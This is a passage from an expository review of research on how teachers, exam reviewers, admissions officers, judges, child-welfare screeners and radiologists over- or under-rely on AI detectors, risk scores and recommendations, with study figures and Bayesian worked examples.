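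In the harsh condition, the average gap was 1.38 points when the grade supposedly came from a colleague and about 14% larger, at 1.58 points, when it supposedly came from AI. After adjusting for the teachers' subjects, counties and backgrounds, Goulas and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the 1.38-point gap.

In the lenient condition, the gap was slightly smaller under the AI label (1.81 compared with 1.93), but the difference was not significant. The confidence interval is wide, from −0.63 to 0.41, so the AI label could have had as large an effect here as it did on harsh grades. However, Goulas and colleagues report that the label's effect differed significantly between the two conditions when they analysed them together.

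The label's effect is also small compared with the errors that remained under both labels. Teachers had an answer key, but their final grades were still, on average, about half of the original three points away from the fair grade in the harsh condition and further away in the lenient one. Some of this gap may reflect honest disagreement about what the work deserved. Every group saw a suggested grade, so the experiment can't separate the influence of the suggested 5 from the teachers' own standards.

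The teachers who deferred to AI did not say they trusted it. On a scale from −5 to +5, their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.0, and they rated the ethics of doing so at −1.3. They also rated the supposed AI grader less able than the supposed colleague. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*). A school that asks its staff whether they trust a detector may therefore learn little about how they will treat its flags.

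In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou suggests that teachers defer to a harsh AI grader they distrust because people take strictness as a sign of competence. The evidence for this is thin. The teachers rated the grader only after entering their own grade, so they may have chosen their ratings partly to justify that grade. Even in the harsh condition, they rated the AI as less able than the colleague, though by a smaller margin, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to the AI because it seemed more competent.

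The effect of the AI label on harsh grades was clear among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or described themselves as good with technology. It was close to zero among the others. Megalokonomou finds this worrying because such teachers tend to lead AI adoption in schools. But the estimates for some of these groups overlap, and Goulas and colleagues advise caution in comparing them.

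The experiment involved one exercise, with no consequences for a real student. Real grading has no list of which answers are right, and teachers do it when they are tired or short of time. These conditions might make them rely more on a suggested grade, or think harder for themselves. *Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026) sets out a registered plan for a larger experiment in which 3,000 teachers would mark real student work, a third of them without AI help.

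### What a detector's report does to a mark

A teacher with an AI detector sees a cheating flag rather than a suggested grade, and one experiment comes closer to that situation. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, asked 214 university teachers to mark the same Chinese-language course paper on online education. Each teacher first saw a report from an invented detector called AcademicCheck, which put the paper's AI content at either 7% or 87%. Half the teachers in each group also saw four sentences of the paper in red, with wording that suggested the sentences needed review. All four were stock phrases with nothing obviously wrong with them.

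These are the average marks out of 100:

| Reported AI content | No highlighting | Four sentences in red |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 73.3 | 71.9 |
| 87% | 60.6 | 51.6 |

The higher percentage lowered the paper's mark by about 13 without highlighting and 20 with it. Highlighting made little difference when the percentage was low, but lowered the mark by another nine when the percentage was high. Teachers who saw 87% also said they would be more likely to ask for a revision or question the student about how they wrote the paper.

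The teachers gave lower ratings for logical structure as well as originality when the report was more alarming. Ratings for structure fell from 4.5 on a seven-point scale with the mildest report to 2.9 with the most alarming one. Believing that AI wrote a paper is a reason to lower its mark for originality, but the structure of an argument is the same whoever wrote it. Suspicion about authorship seems to have affected how the teachers rated qualities they could judge directly from the page.

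The true effect in classrooms is probably smaller. The gap of 13 marks is more than two and a half times the typical spread of marks within a group, which is extraordinarily large for an experiment of this kind. The teachers knew nothing about the student, the two percentages were far apart, and only 16 of the 214 had ever used a detector or AI plagiarism checker. Some may have guessed what the researchers expected. Du and colleagues also excluded a few people for contradictory answers, such as rating the paper highly while believing that AI had written it. That is a coherent opinion, and removing people who hold it would exaggerate the effect. But they excluded only 18 people in total, so this can't explain much of the gap.

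The experiment shows that a report can change a mark when the text stays the same, but it doesn't measure how many wrong flags teachers catch, because an invented detector has no accuracy for them to judge. No published study appears to have randomised whether instructors see a detector's score in real misconduct cases. So nobody knows how many penalised students would have avoided a penalty if the instructor had never seen a score, or how many cheats the score helped to catch.

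### Admissions officers who barely reacted to a score

The best evidence from real decisions in education comes from admissions, where the score predicts success instead of suggesting guilt. Two models that are equally accurate overall can score the same applicant differently, so an applicant's score depends partly on which model the university uses. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested whether this arbitrary difference affects who gets in.

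Researchers worked with a highly selective American university that had stopped requiring standardised tests. They trained one model on one year of past applications and another on two years. Each model estimated an applicant's chance of admission and turned it into a score from 1 to 10. For each of 19,545 applications in the 2021–22 cycle, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see. The officers didn't know which model had produced the score.

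The two models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants (73.2%). Of these applicants, the university admitted about 4.0% of those whose officers saw the lower score and 4.4% of those whose officers saw the higher one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points was not statistically significant (p = 0.21), and it did not grow steadily with the size of the disagreement between the models, as it should have if officers were following the scores. The result was similar when the comparison included only applicants with a 9 or 10 from at least one model.

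Lee and colleagues conclude that they can rule out an effect larger than about one percentage point. But an applicant in this group had only a 4% chance to begin with, so an extra percentage point would raise that chance by a quarter. The experiment is good evidence that the officers did not simply obey the score, but weaker evidence that the choice of model had no effect on anyone.

Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, but this doesn't show that officers used it. The researchers had trained both models to predict the university's past decisions, so applicants with high scores would be admitted more often even if every officer ignored the scores. The officers may have given the scores almost no weight, or they may have used them but disregarded modest differences. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities. It also can't measure how many errors officers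 caught, because a selective admissions decision has no agreed right answer. Lee and colleagues say that their result does not show officers acting as a check on the software.

### The California bar exam

In October 2020, California held its licensing exam for lawyers online for the first time, using ExamSoft software that recorded candidates through their webcams. According to the State Bar of California, 8,920 candidates took the exam remotely. ABA Journal's *Thousands of California bar exam takers have video files flagged for review* reports that 3,190 of them, nearly 36%, had their recordings flagged.

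The files then went through several rounds of review, described in Bloomberg Tax's *Cheating Scandal Aside, New Remote Bar Looks a Lot Like Old One* (2021). An AI tool marked possible anomalies, and a human proctor checked the recording without knowing what the AI had marked, according to ExamSoft. The state bar then reviewed the flagged recordings and sent notices to candidates it still suspected, who could reply in writing before the bar reviewed the recording in more depth. A bar spokesperson told the ABA Journal (*While many jurisdictions had few or no online bar exam testing violations*) that staff upheld a notice only if there was "clear and convincing evidence" of a violation.

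The bar sent 432 notices, so about 86% of flagged candidates never received one. By 8 January 2021 it had upheld 47, and ABA Journal's *California releases bar exam results* reports that it had not upheld 376, with a handful still pending. The bar had found violations by about 1.5% of flagged candidates. If reviewers had treated the flags as proof, more than 3,000 people could have faced penalties ranging from a warning to a score of zero and a mark against their character.

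Many of the notices concerned technical problems, such as silent audio or eyes that moved out of the webcam's view. Face recognition marked one candidate "not present" during an exam he had completed, and the bar later cleared him. Another candidate, Reginald Dulaney, received a notice for using an electronic device. His laptop had crashed during the first essay, and he says he was on the phone to technical support. In a case like his, the candidate did use a device but may not have cheated, and a reviewer can find out only by learning why he was on the phone.

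California's figures show that its reviewers did not defer to the software, but not how well they told the guilty from the innocent. If almost all the flags were wrong, someone who dismissed them all without watching any recordings would also have been right almost every time. Because the standard of proof was high, the bar may have cleared some people who did cheat, and nobody planted known cheats to see whether the reviewers would find them. The Duolingo experiment at least partly measured how well reviewers could tell who had cheated.

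The process also left many people under suspicion for weeks. Candidates with unresolved notices could not take the next exam in February, and the bar withheld their results during hearings and appeals. Erin Joyce, a lawyer who represented some of them, told ABA Journal that the bar had sent the notices without any human review to save time. The bar says that staff reviewed the flagged videos first. Either way, it later dropped 87% of the notices, so its first round of screening was not very accurate.

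Other states pursued a smaller share of their remote candidates. New York investigated 13 of 5,150, compared with California's 432 of 8,920, and Texas sent notices to fewer than 20 of 1,116. Californians were probably not nearly 20 times as likely to cheat as New Yorkers. Each state set its own rules for what counted as a violation, and the reviewers' threshold mattered at least as much as the software's.

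### Flags that nobody reviews

These reviewers all at least looked at their cases, but many flagged exam sessions go unreviewed. In 2021 ProctorU, a proctoring company, stopped selling a service that relied on AI alone. Meazure Learning's *ProctorU to Discontinue Exam Integrity Services That Rely Exclusively on AI* gives one of the reasons: schools and testing authorities were reviewing only about 11% of AI-flagged sessions. An audit at the University of Iowa found a similar figure, 14%. ProctorU also sold human proctoring, so it had a commercial reason to publicise the problem, but the Iowa audit had no connection with the company.

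These figures count unopened reviews, not penalties, so they are consistent with instructors relying on flags too much or too little. EFF, a digital civil-liberties group, concludes from them that instructors must be punishing students over flags they haven't checked. Ailsa Ostovitz's experience with an AI detector suggests that this may happen. But an instructor who never opens a flag may also do nothing about it. i360Gov's *Iowa Universities Patch Holes in Large Online Transition* reports that Iowa's auditors worried about this, and quotes their warning that cheating "may go undetected."

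### Why review may work better in some settings

Nobody has compared these settings directly, and they differ in many ways, so any explanation of the different results is inference. Reviewers' past experience with flags is one likely factor. California's staff had flags on more than a third of candidates, and few people would believe that a third of aspiring lawyers had cheated. Duolingo's proctors uphold about nine in ten genuine alerts, so when they see a fake one, they have reason to think it is probably right. If past experience explains the difference, reviewers will catch a smaller share of a detector's mistakes as the detector improves, although there will be fewer mistakes to catch.

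Reviewers' decisions probably also depend on what they have to find before acting. California's staff needed clear and convincing evidence, and Duolingo's proctors rejected more fake alerts once the guidelines told them to let the test taker off if they saw nothing suspicious. The Greek teachers already had one number in front of them and only had to enter another, without being required to add up the correct answers first.

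Hearing from the accused person may also help reviewers catch errors. The bar dropped most of its notices after candidates had the chance to reply, though a second, more thorough review of the recordings may have contributed as much as the replies. The proctors at Duolingo and the teachers in Du and colleagues' experiment judged without hearing from the person concerned.

The Greek teachers had the answers and still left much of the error in place, so having the evidence is evidently not enough. Evidence that the software lacks, such as the revision history of a flagged essay, may help reviewers more. Admissions officers read recommendation letters that neither model had seen, and the score came with no proposed decision.

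## Do judges and other professionals follow risk scores too much or too little?

Most of the research on criminal courts suggests that judges don't rely too much on risk scores, though critics of the scores expect them to let many errors through, as Duolingo's proctors and the Greek teachers did. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review studies, nearly all from the United States, of the scores that judges see when they decide on bail, sentencing and parole. They conclude that the scores have had at most a modest effect on decisions, that judges often override them, and that the evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance.

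People in laboratory studies were also reluctant to follow scores. In an experiment by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), which the review describes, participants changed their prediction about a defendant in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Green and Chen (2019) found that people who saw an algorithm's prediction were more accurate than people who did not, but still less accurate than the algorithm. They relied on it too little, since on average they would have done better by copying it.

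Frequent overrides are harder to interpret in real courts because the tools are only moderately accurate, so a judge may be right to give them limited weight. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six bail tools whose AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. AUC is the chance that a defendant who went on to miss court or offend had a higher score than one who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. To tell whether judges give the tools too little weight, researchers have to find out whether the judge or the tool is right when they disagree.

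### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The first randomised trial of a risk score in real hearings tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, a judge there either releases the person on a signed promise to return, called a signature bond, or sets cash bail. The PSA uses the person's age and criminal record to give one score from 1 to 6 for the risk that they will miss a hearing and another for the risk that they will commit a new crime. It adds a warning if the risk of violent crime is high. A separate formula turns these scores into a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail.

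Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe the design in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. The court numbered cases in order of arrival. Staff gave the judge a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the record behind them only in even-numbered cases. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and anything the lawyers added. The trial enrolled cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and the results so far cover 1,891 people from its first year.

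These are the shares of cases in which the judge set cash bail, calculated from the counts that Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) give in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*:

| PSA recommendation | Judge had no printout | Judge had the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| All cases | 25% | 26% |

The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw the printout and 69.9% when the judge did not. The printout therefore added only 5.6 percentage points, and most of the agreement came from the judge and the formula reaching the same answer separately. The review gives 70% as the figure for cases with the printout, but that is the figure for cases without it. The printout made the judge harsher in some cases and more lenient in others, so the overall rate of cash bail hardly changed.

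It is difficult to measure whether those changes were improvements. A judge can make a mistake by releasing someone who then commits a crime, or by setting cash bail for someone who would have caused no trouble. Nobody can observe the second mistake directly, because nobody knows what the person would have done if released on a signature bond. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the core problem as evaluating a decision system with data that system produced.

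Random assignment lets researchers compare the number of mistakes between the two groups without knowing the total in either. The groups should contain about the same share of people who would commit no crime on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to more of these people in one group, fewer of them in that group must have received unnecessary cash bail.

In the data Imai and colleagues published, 22.4% of people received a signature bond and then committed a new crime when the judge had no printout, compared with 21.3% when the judge had one. The share who received a signature bond and committed no new crime was 52.4% without the printout and 53.1% with it. Adding the two differences gives about 1.7 fewer mistakes per 100 cases when the judge had the printout. The margin of error on these raw counts is about seven per 100 cases in either direction, so the difference could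 easily be chance.

Ben-Michael and colleagues used a more precise method that adjusts for defendants' characteristics. They too found no significant change in either kind of mistake, whether the outcome was a missed hearing, a new crime or a new violent crime. They could still have missed a benefit or harm of a few percentage points. The trial may also understate the PSA's influence, because the same judge decided cases with and without it and could have applied its logic to both. The results come from about 40% of enrolled cases, and the researchers present them as interim.

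The trial does not show that the judge under-relied on the PSA. The formula recommended cash bail for 36% of people, far more than the judge imposed. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that following it every time would have substantially increased unnecessary cash bail, without a clear reduction in the number of people released in error. For violent crime, the judge alone did better than the formula even if a wrongful release counts as nearly three times as bad as an unnecessary cash bail. For missed hearings, the judge was clearly better only if an unnecessary cash bail counts as at least 1.6 times as bad as a missed hearing. The best rule the researchers found was to follow the formula only when all the risks were high, and even then the estimated gain was less than one percentage point.

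### A city where most judges did worse than the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, reach a much less favorable conclusion about judges. They examined 37,855 bail cases from 2016 to 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city, where an algorithm recommended detention for the riskiest 16% of defendants and release for the rest. The 62 judges overrode 18% of all recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

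A judge might override the algorithm because her values favor releasing more people in general, or because she thinks it is wrong about who is dangerous. To isolate the second reason, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of the 80 miss court or face a new arrest. The algorithm would release the 80 defendants with the lowest scores. The judge's overrides made her decisions worse if only 13 of those 80 would have missed court or faced a new arrest, and better if 19 would have.

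The judge detained some of the 80 lowest-scoring defendants, so we don't know how they would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges roughly at random, so other judges saw similar defendants and released more of them. The researchers plotted misconduct against release rates across judges and extended the line to estimate what would happen if a judge released everyone below a given score.

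They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, so a skilled judge with an algorithm can outperform the algorithm alone.

The better judges differed from the others in how they used information the algorithm lacked. They gave more weight to aggravating facts in the case file, such as a threat to a victim, and in a survey they put more importance on mental health, drug use and money. The weaker judges put more importance on demographic factors such as race. They also detained more people with out-of-state addresses, although such an address is a weak predictor of misbehavior. The better judges did not override the algorithm more often, or for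 defendants with different scores. They had similar politics and experience to the others, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

Weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on bail, they detained more low-risk defendants. Misconduct among the people they released did not measurably change.

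Ten per cent of 62 judges is about six people, and Angelova and colleagues say most of their estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify those six. The method also assumes that judges care only about the risk of misconduct, as the law in that city requires. The results were similar across kinds of misconduct and groups of defendants, which makes it less likely that the judges were simply pursuing other goals.

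These results may not contradict the Wisconsin trial. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only how well the algorithm ranks defendants. In the Wisconsin comparison, the formula's strict cut-off also counted against it. The PSA could rank people as well as the judge does and still recommend cash bail for too many of them. If so, a judge should take its scores seriously but ignore many of its recommendations.

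### Overrides for reasons other than risk

A judge may override a risk score at sentencing without disagreeing with it. In 2003, Virginia introduced a tool that identified low-risk offenders whom judges could divert from prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examined the tool's effects. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary of the study, judges often departed from the tool's recommendation. Age, marital status and employment were each linked to more lenient departures. Black offenders received longer sentences than the tool's advice would imply, which may reflect bias.

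The leniency towards young offenders is the clearest example of risk conflicting with other goals. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them higher scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because young people are less to blame for what they do. A judge can accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still give a short sentence without misjudging the risk. The departures linked to race can't be justified this way, because race is not a legitimate reason for a longer sentence.

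Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendation to divert. Fewer people would have gone to prison, sentences would have been shorter, and reoffending would have risen slightly. This estimate is tentative because it assumes that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. Judges may have imprisoned them because of warning signs the tool did not record.

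The tool's influence fell over time. This is evidence from one state against the fear that judges slowly stop thinking for themselves once they have a score. The judges may have learned the tool's limits, or they may have gradually returned to old habits.

### What happened when Kentucky added a recommendation

Judges in Virginia and Wisconsin received a score and a recommendation together, so it is hard to say which of them had an effect. Albright (2025) separates the two in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, using Kentucky's 2011 bail law. McKay (2025) gives a plain account of the research in *Who decides?*

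Kentucky judges set bail over the phone, usually within a day of the arrest and after a few minutes' discussion. A court officer had already scored the defendant by adding points for 12 facts, such as a pending case or a missed hearing. A score of 0 to 5 was low risk, 6 to 13 was moderate and 14 to 24 was high. The officer could tell the judge the risk level but did not give the score. From June 2011, the law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for those at high risk. The scoring stayed the same. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

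After this law took effect, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%, while the share for high-risk defendants barely changed. Judges already had access to the risk level before the law, which suggests that a recommendation influences them beyond the information it carries.

Albright then compared defendants just below the cut-off (a score of 13) with those just above it (a score of 14), two groups that were almost equally risky. After the law, defendants at 13 were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those at 14. The recommendation can't explain all of that gap, since defendants at 14 were also labelled "high risk" and more often had a felony conviction. But both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 points for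 the recommendation.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the 6.2 points might come from judges who had previously ignored it. To estimate how many had, Albright used the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation does not. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already used the level in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% puts the effect of the recommendation between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Only 16% of defendants just above the cut-off where the recommendation changes avoided money bail, so this is an increase of roughly 30% to 40%.

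She also looked at people arrested for minor offences who had a score of zero. Judges could learn almost nothing new about them from the label "low risk". Yet the share released without money bail rose from 66% to about 81%.

This effect is large for a recommendation that a judge could dismiss in two words, and the court review does not discuss it. But even after the law, judges set money bail for about half of the people for whom the recommendation was no money bail.

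### Who gets the blame

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the consequences of a mistake for the judge. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, people can see the mistake. If the judge sets bail that the person can't pay, nobody learns whether release would have been safe. A judge who worries about criticism therefore has a reason to be harsh. When the legislature recommends release, Albright told McKay, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

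In her model, a judge sets money bail when

chance of misconduct × cost of blame > chance of detention × cost of detaining someone

Suppose money bail always leads to detention, and a judge dreads being blamed for a released defendant's crime four times as much as she dreads detaining someone. She will then set bail for anyone with more than a 25% chance of committing a crime. If a recommendation to release halves the blame, the threshold rises to 50%. She releases more people, even though her estimates of their risk are the same.

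The Kentucky data fit this account but don't prove it, because they don't measure blame. Judges may have followed the recommendation because they felt they should respect the legislature, which issued it. They may also have followed it because departing from it meant giving a reason, which took slightly more effort. Albright's test rules out the idea that recommendations work only by informing judges, but it can't distinguish between blame, duty and convenience.

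If blame does matter, it should also affect a reviewer who dismisses a flag. Suppose a caseworker dismisses a high score and the child later comes to harm. She is easier to blame than a colleague who missed the same danger without a score, because a record shows that the software warned her. If she accepts a false alarm, she can point to the score, and the family's distress may never reach anyone who could criticise her. She might therefore accept a flag that she thinks is wrong. That would look like automation bias, but teaching her to be more sceptical of the software would not help.

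The evidence for this harsher version is mostly anecdotal. Albright cites the Milwaukee district attorney, who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed someone. The calls came partly because the bail did not match the risk assessment. She also quotes a school therapist on the difficulty of overruling an alert: "You have this thing telling you someone is high risk". More systematic evidence comes from Hausman (2024), who found that US immigration officers released half as many people after their software stopped recommending release. But the software's risk predictions changed at the same time, so the missing recommendation may not be the whole cause.

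Fear of blame doesn't explain every decision. The judges in Angelova and colleagues' study overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain, although each override put them at risk of blame. Fear of blame also can't easily explain why the Greek teachers kept a harsh grade, since their decisions had no consequences for anyone.

In schools, fear of blame may instead make teachers less willing to act on a flag. A teacher who penalises an honest student may face an appeal or an angry parent, while one who dismisses a correct cheating flag will probably never hear about it again. How much this protects students from false flags will depend on how easily they can complain, and no study has measured it.

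### Screeners who resisted wrong scores

Staff on the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, work under pressure that should make them follow a high score. For a time, a software fault caused the county's system to miscalculate some of its inputs, so screeners saw incorrect scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the fault and how screeners responded to the wrong scores. The researchers could later work out the correct ones.

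The screeners changed their decisions once they had the tool. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault, and even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

The Duolingo proctors, by contrast, upheld half of the fake alerts in the first study. The difference is probably because the Allegheny screeners could judge the risk for themselves from the caller's account and the family's history, while proctors had to judge from a recording of someone typing. The Allegheny result also concerns scores that were wrong because of a calculation fault, which may clash with the family's records. If the records themselves are misleading, the resulting score will not clash with them.

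### Radiologists who gave AI too little weight

The bail studies can show whether a judge's overrides were good or bad on average, but not how the judge combined the score with other evidence. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) measured this directly by asking 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from past patients and estimate the probability of various conditions. Along with each X-ray, the radiologists saw an AI model's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. Some read the same X-ray with and without the AI, at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their first answer.

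The combined opinion of five specialists served as the correct answer for each patient. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Seeing the patient's clinical history did, which shows that radiologists can make good use of information the AI lacks.

The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions. This made them more accurate when the AI's prediction was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. The AI also improved accuracy when the radiologists were uncertain and reduced it when they were confident.

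Agarwal and colleagues attribute this pattern to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement, which the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated the predictions as independent evidence, although both they and the AI were looking at the same X-ray. A teacher makes the same mistake when she treats a flagged essay's suspiciously smooth prose as additional evidence, because the flag may already reflect that smoothness.

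The AI sometimes made radiologists' judgments worse because they counted the same evidence twice. Giving the AI too little weight can't explain this, since someone who makes only that mistake still moves in the right direction, just not far enough. The researchers estimate that, because of this double counting, a hospital would do best to give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who can't see its prediction.

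The study used an AI model from 2019, and a better one might justify giving even more cases to the AI alone. The readings did not affect patients, although some radiologists could earn a bonus for accuracy. Only 16% of the radiologists thought the software was inaccurate, yet as a group they gave it too little weight. The Greek teachers, by contrast, distrusted AI but still deferred to its harsh grades.

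### How one person can do both

The same reviewer can show both over-reliance and under-reliance, and the Kentucky judges may be an example. The recommendation gave them almost no new information about minor offenders with a score of zero, but it changed their decisions, so they may have given it too much weight. Before the law, they had set money bail for about a third of this group, which suggests that they gave too little weight to the low risk itself.

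The radiologists can make both mistakes in a single estimate. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow on an X-ray and thinks the odds of disease are 3 to 1, or 75%. The AI then gives a warning that is nine times as common in sick patients as in healthy ones. She only half trusts the AI, so she treats the warning as only three times as common. She multiplies her odds by 3 and gets 9 to 1, or 90%.

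Whether she has moved too far or not far enough depends on what the AI detected. If it reacted mostly to the shadow she had already seen, the warning adds little, because among patients with such a shadow it might be only 1.5 times as common in the sick as in the healthy. The correct odds are then 4.5 to 1, or 82%, and she has relied on the AI too much even though she half distrusts it. But if the AI found something she had missed, the full factor of nine applies. The correct odds are then 27 to 1, or 96%, and she has relied on it too little.

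Her answer is 90% in both cases, so her hospital can't tell from it which mistake she made. Advice to trust the AI more would improve her estimate if the AI had found something new, but would otherwise make it worse. She would do better to ask what the AI was reacting to, if the software can show her.

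## How do prior beliefs decide which flags are followed?

The studies of judges and radiologists mostly report averages, which can't show who benefits from an override. A judge's prior beliefs about a defendant can determine whether that defendant benefits from one.

Prior beliefs can affect a reviewer's response to a flag in four ways. They can change how likely the suspicion seems before the reviewer sees the flag, how reliable the flag seems, what further evidence the reviewer looks for, and how sure the reviewer must be before acting. All four look the same to an observer, who sees the reviewer follow a flag on one student and dismiss an identical flag on another. But not all of them involve a mistake, and a remedy for one may not work for the others.

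### One flag and three starting beliefs

Suppose proctoring software gives three students the same flag, with a likelihood ratio of 90, as in the earlier example of 10,000 exam sessions. Before seeing the flags, the reviewer put the students' chances of having cheated at 0.5%, 2% and 8%, based on what she knew about each of them.

| Chance of cheating before the flag | Odds before | Odds after | Chance after the flag |
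|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 to 199 | 90 to 199 | 31% |
| 2% | 1 to 49 | 90 to 49 | 65% |
| 8% | 8 to 92 | 720 to 92 | 89% |

If she acts whenever cheating is more likely than not, she clears the student whose probability of cheating started at 0.5% and penalises the other two. She gave all three flags the same, correct weight, though someone who saw only her decisions might think she trusted the software too much in two cases and too little in the other.

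Whether her decisions are right depends on her starting beliefs. If the student she put at 8% really belonged at 2%, she is 89% sure when she should be 65% sure. Bayes' rule doesn't correct a bad starting belief, because if the starting odds are four times too high, the final odds are too.

Starting beliefs matter most when a flag is moderately strong, because a reviewer would treat all three students alike if the flag were very strong or very weak. With a likelihood ratio of 1,000, roughly that of Pangram's flags on published abstracts, even the student who started at 0.5% would end at 83%. With a ratio of 2, roughly that of the Louisville priority scores, even the student who started at 8% would end at only 15%.

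### When a belief about a group is wrong, and when it is unfair

The reviewer in this example knew something about each student. Often a reviewer knows little more than a name, a face or a nationality, so their starting belief about the person comes from an idea about the group.

Suppose she starts by assuming a 2% chance of cheating for students from one group and 0.5% for everyone else. Those estimates are inaccurate if both groups cheat equally often, or if the difference is real but smaller than she thinks. She may have based them on misconduct records, but a university that checks one group more closely will catch more of its members even if they cheat no more than others.

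Even an accurate group average can mislead a reviewer about a particular student. If members of the group cheat more only because they take more unsupervised online courses, two students in the same online course should have the same starting probability of having cheated. A reviewer who has already accounted for the course and then raises the probability because of the student's group counts the same risk twice.

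Now suppose that the belief is accurate and she has no better information. The software flags 90% of cheats and 1% of honest students, and each group sits 10,000 exams:

| Share who cheat | Cheats flagged | Honest students flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 180 | 98 | 65% |
| 0.5% | 45 | about 100 | 31% |

If she penalises a flagged student only when the chance of cheating is above 50%, she penalises everyone flagged in the 2% group and nobody in the other. She then gives 98 false penalties, and 45 flagged cheats go unpenalised, which is the fewest mistakes she can make if she knows only the flag and the group. But an honest student in the 2% group has a 1% chance of a false penalty in every exam, while an honest student in the other group has none, only because of what other people in their groups have done.

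Economists call it statistical discrimination when people use beliefs about a group to judge its individual members. US anti-discrimination law can treat a bail judge's decisions as discriminatory if the judge releases Black and white defendants with the same actual risk at different rates, even if the judge's beliefs about the groups are accurate.

If she instead used the same starting probability of 1.25% for all 20,000 exams, every flagged student would have a 53% chance of having cheated, and she would act on every flag. She would catch the other 45 cheats but penalise about 100 more honest students. It would be better to look for evidence about each flagged student before penalising anyone. A revision history or recording that is ten times more common among honest students than among cheats outweighs a fourfold difference in the starting odds.

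The same objection doesn't apply to beliefs about a student's own conduct, such as how they write in class. It also doesn't apply to the belief that cheating is common in a particular take-home exam, since that belief covers everyone who took it.

### The other three routes

Two reviewers who start from the same probability can still read a flag differently. A teacher who has heard that detectors misjudge non-native writers may give less weight to a flag on a non-native writer's work. This is correct if the detector has that weakness, as the seven tested in 2023 did on short TOEFL essays. But a teacher who doubts detectors only when they flag a favourite student is making a mistake.

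Beliefs also affect what a reviewer looks for next. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 100 students whom a teacher trusts and 100 whom he distrusts, and that their revision histories would clear 80 in each group. He opens the history for 90% of the students he trusts, because he expects an innocent explanation, but for only 40% of the others. If he penalises everyone he hasn't cleared, he penalises 28 of the trusted students and 68 of the distrusted ones. He may have judged every history he opened fairly, in which case a school that audited only his reasoning about the evidence in each file would find nothing wrong.

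Finally, a reviewer can believe that two students are equally likely to have cheated and still treat them differently. A teacher might fail one student when she is 65% sure of cheating, but want to be 90% sure before failing another because she likes the second student's parents. A higher standard can also be fair. If a finding of misconduct would make one student lose a visa and the other lose a few marks, a mistake would do far more harm to the first, so a careful reviewer would want to be surer in that case.

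Most studies record only the final decision, which can't separate these routes. Asking for the reviewer's estimate before and after the flag can help separate them. For example, a reviewer who moves from 2% to 65% on one student and from 8% to 89% on another has given both flags a likelihood ratio of about 90. If the second estimate had risen to 95% instead, the reviewer would have given that flag a ratio of about 220, and the different starting probabilities could not explain the gap between the two ratios.

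### Dutch citizens and Dutch civil servants

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc coined the term "selective adherence" for the Dutch experiments that are its best-known tests. Participants considered a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some heard that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

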